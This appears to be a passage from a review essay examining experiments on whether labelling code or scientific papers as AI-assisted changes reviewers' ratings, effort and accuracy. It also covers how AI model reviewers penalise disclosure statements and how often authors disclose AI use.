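In code review, one programmer examines a change another wants to make to a piece of software, comments on it and decides whether to accept it. The author usually submits the change as a *pull request*, which shows the old and new lines of code, the author's name and a short description.

A code reviewer's job is much like the policy editor's, and pull requests increasingly show whether the author used AI. Code also suits experiments on labels, because a program that crashes is faulty regardless of the reviewer's taste, and researchers can plant faults. But most of these experiments have recorded what reviewers thought of the code or how long they looked at it, not whether they found the faults.

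### Marking down the coder but not the code

The 9% drop in competence ratings that Acar and colleagues reported comes from a larger study by Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu at a technology company with nearly 29,000 software engineers. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) gives the detailed figures. In the experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code. The researchers told each engineer that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI assistance.

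Engineers rated a code author as less competent when told the author had used AI, but they marked down the code itself only a little, if at all. They rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale when told the author had used AI and 6.80 when told the author hadn't, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Their ratings of the code were 6.90 and 7.02 (p = 0.265). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the difference, so the AI label could have lowered the code's rating by as much as a third of a point, about half the drop in the competence rating.

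Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when the code was labeled as AI-assisted. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, incorrectly reported this as a 9% lower rating of the code itself.

Engineers who had never used the company's own AI tool took 0.90 points off the author's rating, while those who had used it did not significantly penalize the author. If the deduction were just a fair allowance for the AI's help, the users should have made it too, since they should know best how much of the work such a tool does. The lower rating could still be fair, because the users may have known that the tool contributed very little. They also had a motive to be lenient, because marking the author down would have meant criticizing their own way of working.

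Reviewers lowered their ratings for AI use by 0.83 points when the author was a woman and by 0.41 when the author was a man. They also guessed that a woman who used AI had contributed 35% of the work and a man 40%, though the code was the same. These guesses did not fully explain women's lower ratings.

Male engineers' average rating dropped by 0.41 points when they used AI, which is more than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size. The averages therefore don't support Gai's statement in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’: Study reveals hidden barrier to AI adoption* that men face no penalty. The extra penalty for women is also uncertain. If the four groups of reviewers were equally large, the gap between the drops for women and men is about 1.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger among male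 reviewers who had not used the company's tool. They rated a woman 1.79 points (0.89 standard deviations) lower if she had used AI.

The researchers think engineers avoid AI because they expect this penalty. The company had installed its coding assistant on every work device and promoted it for a year, and had measured productivity gains of up to 30% in its own tests. By the end of the year, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had tried it. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one.

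That is a big difference, but few engineers can have been in the second group. When the researchers asked whether a manager who knew about their AI use would think less of their coding, women's answers averaged 1.96 out of 7 and men's 1.75, close to complete disagreement. The survey also cannot show whether engineers expected to be judged before they avoided the tool or after. Some may have avoided it because they feared for their reputation, as Almog's freelancers did when others could see their AI use. Others may have disliked the tool for other reasons and assumed their managers felt the same.

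### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

A similar experiment at Microsoft had a very different result. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code each, which produced 1,788 reviews. The supposed authors had names that suited either sex, such as Reese and Pat. Two were at Level 1, a junior grade, and two were Principal Engineers. For one author of each rank, the description ended with a statement that AI had helped generate the code, and for the other, with a statement that no AI had been involved.

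The AI sentence changed the rating of the author's competence by −0.034 on a standardized scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. The researchers also detected no effect on ratings of the code, how lazy the author seemed, whether reviewers would recommend hiring the author, or how many comments they left. On the same scale, the average penalty in Gai's experiment would be about −0.28, and the smaller penalty for men about −0.19. Both are outside the interval, so the difference between the companies is unlikely to be due to chance.

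Butler and colleagues think the main reason is habituation, meaning that people stop holding AI use against a colleague once they and everyone around them use it. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code at least occasionally, and they rated their comfort with others knowing this at about 6 out of 7. At Gai's company, only 41% had ever used the assistant.

The numbers from the two companies fit this account surprisingly well. In Gai's experiment, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not used the tool and 0.02 among those who had. If 41% of reviewers were users, as in the company as a whole, the average penalty would be

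0.59 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

which is close to the actual 0.31. If 97.8% were users, as at Microsoft, it would be

0.022 × 0.46 + 0.978 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

which is almost exactly what Butler's team found. The second match is partly luck, since their confidence interval also includes penalties several times as large.

This calculation works whether using AI changes people's attitudes or people who already favour AI choose to use it. Gai's engineers chose whether to try the tool, so perhaps those who adopted it already saw nothing wrong with AI. The Microsoft result is some evidence against that explanation. When nearly everyone uses AI, the users must include many people who would not have used it at a company where it was optional and less popular. If their attitudes had stayed the same, those people should still have marked AI users down. However, Microsoft sells AI coding tools and may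 attract engineers who already liked AI.

### Whether reviewers noticed the sentence

Many of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the sentence about AI. It had no icon or highlighting, and the researchers did not ask participants afterwards whether they had seen it. They looked for mentions of AI in the optional written feedback, and found them in 28 of 238 comments on code with the sentence (12%) and 7 of 236 comments on code without it (3%). Some people therefore noticed the sentence, but these counts are a poor guide to how many, because a reviewer can read it without mentioning it.

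As a rough calculation, suppose the sentence affected only the reviewers who noticed it. If half of them did, a true average effect of −0.130, the bottom of the confidence interval, would mean a penalty of −0.26 among them, slightly smaller than the penalty in Gai's experiment. If only a third noticed, the penalty among them could be −0.39. So the result rules out a penalty as large as Gai's only if at least 46% of reviewers noticed the sentence.

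There are reasons to think that more than 46% of participants noticed the AI sentence. It made up a good part of the short description, and after each of the four reviews, participants had to answer a question that told them to look at the description. But only 48% of their answers to that question, which asked for the author's rank, matched the rank shown. Butler and colleagues suspect that participants thought the question was too easy and answered with the rank they thought the code deserved. If participants had instead overlooked the rank, which was at the top of the page, many of them probably overlooked the AI sentence too.

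Other differences between the experiments might also have hidden a penalty. Each Microsoft engineer saw two authors who used AI and two who did not, so anyone who guessed the purpose could have deliberately treated them equally. Participants also emailed their results to the study coordinator, which may have discouraged criticism of AI at a company that sells it. The wording was also mild, since it described a named person as assisted by AI. Coding tools such as Claude Code now add a standard line listing the AI as a co-author, and reviewers may react differently to that.

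Habituation still seems the best single explanation, because Gai's results predicted it. It would be easy to test properly by showing the same prominent label to reviewers at several companies with different levels of AI use, then asking them to recall its wording.

Using AI may not be enough to stop people from penalizing others for it, given the results for frequent AI users in Schilke and Reimann's experiments and for managers in the time-report game. Microsoft's engineers used AI and also worked for a company that approved of it. An employer's approval is not enough by itself either, because Gai's company had promoted its tool heavily and the engineers who had not tried it still penalized those who used AI. The task may also matter, since an engineer can read a colleague's code, while the managers had to decide whether to believe a claim they could not check.

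### Lower ratings for junior engineers

The Microsoft engineers did respond to the author's rank. The researchers had assigned the code to authors at random, but the engineers rated junior authors 0.178 lower for competence than senior ones on the standardized scale, and their code 0.148 lower. They thought code was of lower quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. Senior and junior reviewers marked down junior authors and their code to about the same extent.

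An engineer's rank is a reasonable guide to code that nobody has read yet, since experienced engineers probably make fewer mistakes. It may also be a reasonable guide to security after a quick review, because security flaws are easy to miss. Relying on rank is harder to excuse for readability, which reviewers can judge by reading the code. Students in an earlier experiment by Yabesi and colleagues did not rate code differently according to the author's seniority, and Butler's team suggests that professionals have learned to treat rank as a sign of expertise.

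Reviewers left about as many comments on junior authors' code as on senior authors' code. If closer checking had caused the lower marks, reviewers would probably have left more comments, though the number of comments doesn't measure their quality. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of those faults reviewers found.

Butler and colleagues also use the result to interpret records of real code reviews. An analysis of more than two million reviews at Google found that senior engineers had 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance to their changes than junior ones. This could be because they write better code or because reviewers go easier on them. To compare the Google figure with their own, the researchers converted it to standard deviations:

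ln(0.38) × √3 ÷ π ≈ −0.53

Butler's team then divided the 0.178 effect of rank in their experiment by 0.53 and estimated that about a third of the difference at Google comes from the label, and the rest from the work or other circumstances. They treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The comparison is very rough because a low rating in an experiment is not the same as resistance from a colleague.

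The author's rank affected the reviews, so these engineers were not judging the code alone. They could still have cared about AI use without reacting to the sentence about it, which was probably harder to notice than the author's job title. The title stayed at the top of the page beside a name and picture, while the AI sentence was in the text below.

### Reviewers of machine-written code before today's tools

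Researchers tested machine labels on code before language models could write much of it. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, recruited 37 computer science students to review 60 real pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Each pull request came with a picture that presented its author as a man, a woman or a machine. The machine was a type of automated repair tool that predates large language models, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). The researchers made two versions of the experiment, with different labels on the same pull requests, to compare decisions about identical code.

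Students accepted 78.0% of the pull requests with the machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept code from machines, but that conclusion depends heavily on the high acceptance rate for pull requests with a woman's picture. With about 570 decisions under each label, chance could easily produce the gap of 1.7 percentage points between machines and men.

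Afterwards, the students acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as large as any gender bias, but in their decisions the gap between women and men was nearly three times as large as the gap between men and machines. Reviewers' descriptions of their own standards may therefore be a poor guide to what they do. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), in which developers report being less willing to accept AI-generated changes that have passed automated tests.

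The machine label did not make the students take longer. They spent an average of 21.7 seconds on code labeled as written by machines, the same as for men, and 20.8 seconds on code labeled as written by women. They had only 25 seconds for each pull request, which left little room for a difference. The researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the students' greater readiness to accept code labeled as women's could have been a mistake or an improvement.

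In a later experiment, people who knew that AI had written the code fixed more faults. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people from a university three small Java projects. GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written parts of each project from prompts the researchers chose so that the code would contain typical errors. In a zoo management program, for instance, Copilot gave a lion feathers. The researchers told half the participants that AI had written parts of the code. Of the other 14, 11 never realized it.

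The informed group fixed 57.7% of the faults and the other group 44.6% (p = 0.042), an average difference of between one and two of the 12 faults per person. The informed group did better on eight of the faults, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched the code more and reported a heavier mental workload.

The label may have helped participants know what kind of mistake to look for. Several said that Copilot's code was tidy but its logic was unreliable, so they paid less attention to syntax and more to what the code was meant to do. A label can provide this information if it is true, but not if researchers assign it at random. Its value also depends on reviewers knowing the tool's current weaknesses, since someone who expects errors that current models no longer make will look for the wrong mistakes.

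Some of the informed group's advantage may have come from Copilot rather than greater suspicion, since participants could use it to help with the repairs and the informed group used it more often. Every part they had to check was faulty, so the experiment could not show whether the label would also have led them to "repair" correct code. With only 14 people in each group and a p-value just under 0.05, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

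### Looking longer at labelled code

Professional developers also spend more time on code when they think AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files. The code came from two popular open-source projects, in versions old enough that people must have written all of it. The researchers labeled some passages as written by "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, and varied which participants saw the labels.

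The label made the most difference where the code was complicated. Participants looked at one six-line passage with several nested conditions for about 15 seconds without the label and 20 seconds with it. The label added 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. It made almost no difference to the time they spent on very short or simple passages.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time but were no more thorough. They base this on how far the eye jumps from one point to the next. The jumps are short when someone reads line by line and long when someone skims, and the label had no detectable effect on their length. But jump length is an imperfect measure of thoroughness, because a reviewer who reads each line twice, or stops to work out what a condition does, might make jumps of the same length as one who reads each line once. The extra time may or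 may not have gone into useful thought.

Counting the faults each person found would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not do so. They planted faults, such as wrong variables and function calls, in all four files only to make the task realistic, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

The label included the instruction that someone had supposedly typed into CodeForgeAI, and some of the extra time may have come from using that instruction rather than from distrust. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the instruction and the code to see whether they matched, while others read it first to learn what the code was for. A human author's statement of what the code should do might have slowed them down just as much. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of distrust, researchers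 would need to show some reviewers the same instruction without mentioning AI.

Interviews after the task suggest that the label also changed how some people interpreted the code. One game developer said that oddly complicated code from a person probably has a reason, but the same code from an AI just looks strange. That suspicion was misplaced in this experiment, because a person had written every line. With real AI code, it might help a reviewer find needless complexity, or it might lead them to remove code that served a purpose.

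Reviewers responded to the label in different ways. Most participants (20 of 32) said they applied the same standards to all the code. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, because they expected the logic to be sound, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A label could therefore help one reviewer find a certain kind of error and distract another from it, with little change in the average. Khojah's team blames vague company policies that tell engineers to be extra careful with AI code without explaining what to check.

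### Accepting changes that are wrong

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured whether a label leads reviewers to make better decisions. Their 385 participants reviewed code changes that included a suggested revision, a small edit of the kind a programmer can accept on GitHub with one click. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others, and the label attributed it to either a person or an AI. The researchers also varied the code's complexity.

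This design allows both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it can distinguish a more discerning reviewer from a stricter one. The label had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions, but reviewers were more likely to accept an incorrect revision when the code was complex. The researchers had expected reviewers under strain to rely more on a ready-made suggestion, and thought its supposed source might then matter more. They found no good evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

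The experiment detected no effect, but it could have missed a fairly large one. If half the participants saw an incorrect revision and made one decision about it, there were only about 96 of these decisions under each label. If people accepted around half of the incorrect revisions, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, and a much lower chance of detecting one of 10. A 10-point difference would still matter to a company, because it could mean that adding a label cuts wrong acceptances from 50% to 40%.

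Khojah's participants spent the most extra time on complicated code, and Singh's participants wrongly accepted such code more often. If extra time reliably exposed errors, an AI label should have reduced the effect of complexity on wrong acceptances in Singh's experiment, but there was no clear sign that it did. The two experiments had different participants and tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the extra time achieves little.

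Reviewers have room to improve, whatever the label. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged AI-written statements of what should be true after a piece of code runs. They recognized 73.9% of the correct statements but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If they misclassified all the rest, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, less than half that of the radiologists who judged diagnoses in Gaube's first experiment. They also leaned towards accepting statements (C was about 0.33) and were no less confident when they were wrong. For one function, 92% recognized the correct statement but only 10% spotted the incorrect one. All the statements came from AI, so the results cannot show whether programmers would have been more or less careful with a colleague's.

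The table shows what each of the label experiments measured.

| Experiment | Participants | Type of measure | Difference with an AI or machine label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gai and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | Rating | Coder's competence 0.62 points lower; no significant change for the code |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Rating | No detectable change for coder or code |
| | | Effort | No detectable change in number of comments |
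| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Decision, not scored as right or wrong | Accepted 78.0%, compared with 79.7% for men and 84.4% for women |
| | | Effort | Same average time as for men |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 people at a university | Effort | More searching and a heavier workload |
| | | Errors fixed | 57.7%, compared with 44.6% without the information |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Effort | Up to 60% more time looking at the code |
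| Singh and colleagues | 385 participants | Errors accepted and correct work rejected | No statistically supported change |

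## Scientific papers judged by human and AI reviewers

Code reviewers can often settle a doubt by running the program, but reviewers of scientific papers can rarely repeat the experiments and have to judge from the text whether the authors did them properly. It is now common for authors to use AI to write papers and for some reviewers to use it to write reviews. Machine-learning conferences are a good place to study the effects because their reviewers give numerical ratings. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects.

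Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and two similar conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each paper and review came from AI, and flagged any with an estimate above 15%. In unflagged ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, flagged papers scored 4.15 on average, compared with 5.12 for other papers.

This gap does not measure a provenance discount, because nobody showed the reviewers a label and the two groups contain different papers. Inexperienced authors may use AI more and also do weaker research, and some research areas may have both more AI use and lower ratings. The flagged papers were also unusual, making up only about 3% of papers at ICLR 2025. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 64% of the papers submitted a year later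 disclosed AI use. The 4.15 probably describes papers whose authors left a lot of AI prose in place, and many papers with lighter AI use must be in the other group.

On four-point scales, reviewers scored flagged papers 0.31 points lower for presentation and 0.36 lower for soundness. Dislike of AI prose should mostly affect presentation, so the lower soundness scores are slight evidence that the research was weaker, although a reviewer irritated by the prose may mark everything down.

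To compare papers of similar quality, Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and grouped the papers by that review's rating. They then compared the remaining reviews within each group. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer had rated 3 or lower, human reviewers rated flagged papers about one point below the others. Among papers rated 8 or higher, there was almost no difference. The researchers conclude that human reviewers penalize weak AI-assisted papers but not strong ones.

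This control can overstate or understate the discount. A paper rated 3 may be terrible, or it may be decent and have drawn a harsh reviewer. If flagged papers are worse on the whole, more of the flagged 3s will be terrible, and other reviewers will rate them lower even without prejudice. The control also hides any discount that all reviewers share. If every reviewer takes a point off papers that sound like AI, a flagged paper that deserves a 6 gets a 5 from the set-aside reviewer and a 5 from everyone else. An unflagged paper that deserves a 5 gets the same ratings, so the comparison shows no discount.

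Reviews written with AI help gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but gave strong papers about the same. This narrows the gap between good and bad work, which suggests that AI-assisted reviews were less sensitive to quality rather than more generous overall. Their leniency towards weak papers also explains most of what had looked like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. Papers flagged as AI-assisted made up 6.2% of the weakest group and only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from that leniency.

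When the researchers had GPT-4o write reviews on its own, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Newer models may do better, but an AI reviewer that scores papers this way would be of little use even if it ignored labels.

### Experiments with abstracts

Researchers can remove the confounding by deciding at random which texts come from AI. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, using the abstracts of 45 published computer science papers. They asked 297 people with a background in the field to edit three abstracts each, either the published ones or versions written by GPT-4o, and told about half of them where the abstracts came from. The researchers picked one of each editor's abstracts at random, and the editor won $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

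The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one and scored it from 0 to 100. A score above 50 counted as acceptance.

| Abstract before editing | Editor knew the source? | Average characters changed | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-generated | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-generated | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

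Whether an abstract started out as AI or human text made no significant difference to acceptance. Nobody told the reviewers which abstracts had started out as AI text, so the trial shows that edited AI abstracts can be about as acceptable as edited human ones. It doesn't show that reviewers would ignore a label identifying the AI abstracts.

Across all the abstracts, those with more edits were more likely to be accepted, but the amount of editing cannot fully explain acceptance, since the group with the fewest changes had the highest rate. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people who knew they were editing AI text made more careful stylistic changes. They may be right, but the rise in acceptance from 70.6% to 77.3% could also be chance (p = 0.081). Labels had the clearest effect on human-written abstracts, which people edited less when they knew a person had written them (p = 0.045). That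 looks like deference to a human author, and it made no difference to acceptance.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one that a small AI model wrote from the paper, and the original as edited by that model. About half the readers were told which version they were rating, and the others had to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as expected by chance, and recognized only 3 of 33 AI-generated abstracts.

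The table gives readers' estimated average trust in each version, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Version | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| Human-written, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |

Knowing the source did not lower trust in any version. It raised trust in the human-written abstracts but hardly raised it in the AI-generated ones, which went from slightly more trusted than the human-written ones to slightly less. Of the readers who knew the sources, 55% chose the AI-edited version as their favourite of the three. These readers seem to have had no objection to AI as an editor, unlike the readers of fiction who marked down "a person using AI" about as much as AI alone.

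With only about 35 people in each group, these differences are imprecise. The guessers were also an odd comparison group, because the researchers had asked them to look for signs of AI. Their comments suggest this took some of their attention. They discussed pronouns, tone and clumsy phrases, while readers who knew the source wrote more about missing numbers and results. One guesser blamed AI for needlessly complicated phrases that a person had written. If looking for signs of AI also distracts real reviewers, an honest label might improve their reviews by ending the search, even if it slightly disadvantages the author.

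Readers also chose the version they had already examined in detail less often than expected by chance (22% compared with 33%). Close reading may reveal more to dislike, so a label that prompts closer reading could lower ratings even if readers had no prejudice against AI.

### Changing only the AI-use statement

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of disclosing AI use by giving AI reviewers papers that were identical except for the disclosure statement. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, all of which had a section describing the authors' use of AI, and replaced only the body of that section. The new statements ranged from no AI use to AI having done everything. Between these extremes, AI had helped with writing, code or research, or an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review.

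Six AI models then filled in a review form based on ICLR's, with ratings from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The researchers asked five of them, all language models, for either a rating alone or a written review followed by a rating. The sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. Each model reviewed every version assigned to it twice, because a model can rate the same paper differently the second time. The resulting 23,652 reviews cost about $1,380.

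The table shows how much the average rating changed compared with the same papers when they stated that the authors had used no AI. Where there are two figures, the first is for a rating alone and the second is for a rating after a written review.

| AI reviewer | Writing help | Research agent | AI did everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03, +0.05 | −0.13, −0.04 | −0.45, −0.22 |
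| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05, +0.03 | −0.19, −0.13 | −0.37, −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07, +0.13 | −0.14, −0.03 | −4.12, −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03, −0.07 | −0.09, +0.03 | −0.42, −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06, −0.03 | −0.48, −0.32 | −0.52, −0.43 |

No reviewer significantly penalized papers for AI help with writing, and none of the four tested on help with code and research significantly penalized either kind of help. The 95% confidence intervals are fairly good evidence that any penalty for assistance is small, because none extends more than 0.21 points below zero. Every reviewer significantly penalized papers that said AI had done everything. Of the six reviewers, only Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalized the statement about a research agent.

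The size of the models' penalty for full AI authorship is hard to interpret because the statement disclosing it was the only one admitting AI use that did not add that the authors took responsibility for the paper. The missing guarantee may account for part of the penalty. Leysen and colleagues also tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and their agent statement was blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "helped" with experiments.

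Writing a review first reduced the penalty for the research agent in all five language models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty for full AI authorship fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, but the pattern resembles what Antoniou's model predicts, that a discount based on beliefs about quality should fade as the reviewer takes in more evidence. The models saw the same paper both times, but a model that has just listed the paper's strengths and weaknesses can base its score on more than the statement.

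Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts an AI agent's experiments should check the data and code rather than lower the rating. They point out that nobody would mark a paper down because a master's student had collected the data. That is mostly right, although a reviewer who cannot check the data has some reason to care who collected it. This experiment, like most label experiments, can't show whether the penalty matches a real difference in quality. It also did not measure whether any of the models could tell sound papers from defective ones.

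The models disagreed about quality. Jev's most likely ratings for the papers averaged 8.43, while Haiku's ratings averaged 3.95. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

### How a small drop becomes a rejection

On a ten-point scale scored in steps of two, an average drop of 0.19 points means that roughly one review in ten fell by a whole level. A drop of one level can decide the outcome for a paper near the cut-off.

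Leysen and colleagues estimated how many decisions would change by simulating a conference where a single AI reviewer ranked all 150 papers and the top 41 were accepted, based on ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%. At first, every paper carried a statement that its authors had used no AI. The researchers then took one accepted paper at a time, switched its statement to the one about a research agent, and checked whether its new review still placed it above the best rejected paper.

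Some accepted papers would be rejected in any second review, because the models are not perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore also had the models review each accepted paper again with its statement unchanged, and subtracted the share rejected in that review.

| AI reviewer | Average drop in rating | Extra share of accepted papers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, rating alone | 0.19 | 18 points |
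| Sonnet, after a review | 0.13 | 10 points (not significant) |
| Argon, rating alone | 0.48 | 16 points |
| Argon, after a review | 0.32 | 8 points |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 points |
| Jev, average of its probabilities | 0.44 | 77 points |

The average drop predicts the number of rejections poorly. When Sonnet and Argon gave only a rating, Sonnet's average drop was less than half of Argon's, but it led to slightly more rejections. The number of rejections depends on which papers fall and how many others are close enough to overtake them.

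The two rows for Jev come from the same reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely rating is 8 and the average is 7.2. If a statement about an AI agent changes the chances to 52% and 48%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the average falls to 7.04. Jev's averages took 111 different values across the 150 papers. Many accepted papers were just above the cut-off, so a small fall put most of them below it. A conference that wanted finer rankings might well choose the average, which would make it much harder on authors who disclosed AI use.

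These percentages are not forecasts, because real conferences use several reviewers and a senior researcher who makes a recommendation. As with a panel of judges rating stories, more reviewers would not necessarily protect the author, and averaging their ratings also makes the scale finer. Luck already plays a large part in which papers are accepted. When two committees at another conference, NeurIPS, independently judged 882 papers in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

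It is not known whether human reviewers would react the same way. Leysen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper, and no such test seems to have appeared in the few weeks since. Gai's and Butler's teams ran similar experiments, but with code instead of papers.

A large conference could fairly easily test whether a statement disclosing AI use lowers a paper's ratings by hiding the statement from a random half of its reviewers. Human ratings of ICLR papers have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so about 1,200 reviews with the statement and 1,200 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point drop. ICLR had nearly 47,000 reviews in 2025.

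### Whether to admit it

An author who let an AI agent run the experiments has to decide whether to disclose it, just as the workers who used AI did. Those workers lost more trust when somebody else revealed it than when they admitted it. An author who cares only about their own prospects does better by hiding it if the chance of exposure times the penalty for exposure is smaller than the penalty for disclosure.

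Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and that an honest statement would reduce this to 40%. If the conference discovers a false statement, it will reject the paper, and the author considers the damage to their reputation as bad as losing another 50 percentage points. Being honest loses the author 10 points, compared with 100 for being caught, so the author expects to lose less by hiding if the chance of exposure is below 10%. At a 4% chance, the expected loss from hiding is 4 points.

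The conference could make honesty the better choice by catching more people who hide their use of AI or by punishing them more severely. Tripling the penalty for exposure would be enough in this example, since 4% of 300 is 12, but it would also triple the harm to anyone wrongly accused. Alternatively, the conference could withhold the disclosure statement from reviewers. Disclosure would then carry no penalty, so even a small chance of exposure would be enough to favor honesty. Leysen and colleagues recommend that conferences consider withholding the statement from AI reviewers.

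Authors who hide their use of AI are also much less likely to be exposed if they check its work thoroughly. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the conference may reject papers that show extensive or careless AI use without disclosure, especially where this has led to false claims or invented references. Invented references are easy to find, but an author who checks for them can remove them before submitting.

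Honest authors may also benefit from disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that a statement made in advance can help an author if a detector wrongly flags them for breaking the rules.

### How many authors disclose

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, nearly always one that required disclosure. But of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they examined, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

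They calculated this ratio by dividing the estimated proportion of AI content by the disclosure rate, so the figures imply about 17% AI content. The method works for large groups of papers and cannot identify which authors used AI. It may mistake formulaic technical prose or the writing habits of non-native English speakers for AI text. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms.

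Many authors who didn't disclose may not have known the rule or may have thought that polishing a sentence didn't count, so the ratio doesn't show that 39 in every 40 were hiding something. The policies seem to have done little to increase disclosure, since two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about two-thirds of journals had one.

*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found that disclosure of AI use in economics working papers rose from almost none in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. Only about one in eight papers that a detector flagged disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven papers that disclosed it were flagged. Most disclosures concerned tasks such as coding or data work, which leave no trace in the prose. Comparing detected text with disclosures therefore misses much of the AI use that matters most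 to the results.

Authors also disclose far more when a conference asks them prominently. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, and 64% of submissions did so. These authors were competing for scarce places and knew reviewers might read their statements, so they had at least as much reason as journal authors not to disclose. Much of the nondisclosure in journals was therefore probably due to forgetfulness or confusion about the rules.

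The ICLR authors mostly disclosed harmless uses of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the text and 16.1% mentioned code. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the task for which the 109 researchers in their survey considered disclosure most necessary. Almost half listed things the authors had not used AI for. One statement, which a detector identified as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 submissions, though it may have been accurate for some of them.

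For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes a disclosure section mandatory. Authors must report using AI for certain tasks, including designing experiments, implementing methods, interpreting results and helping with proofs. The policy only recommends disclosing its use for others, such as improving readability. It also offers a template, very similar to one that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed, in which authors list which of the tasks requiring disclosure they used AI for and which they did not, then describe how they checked the work.

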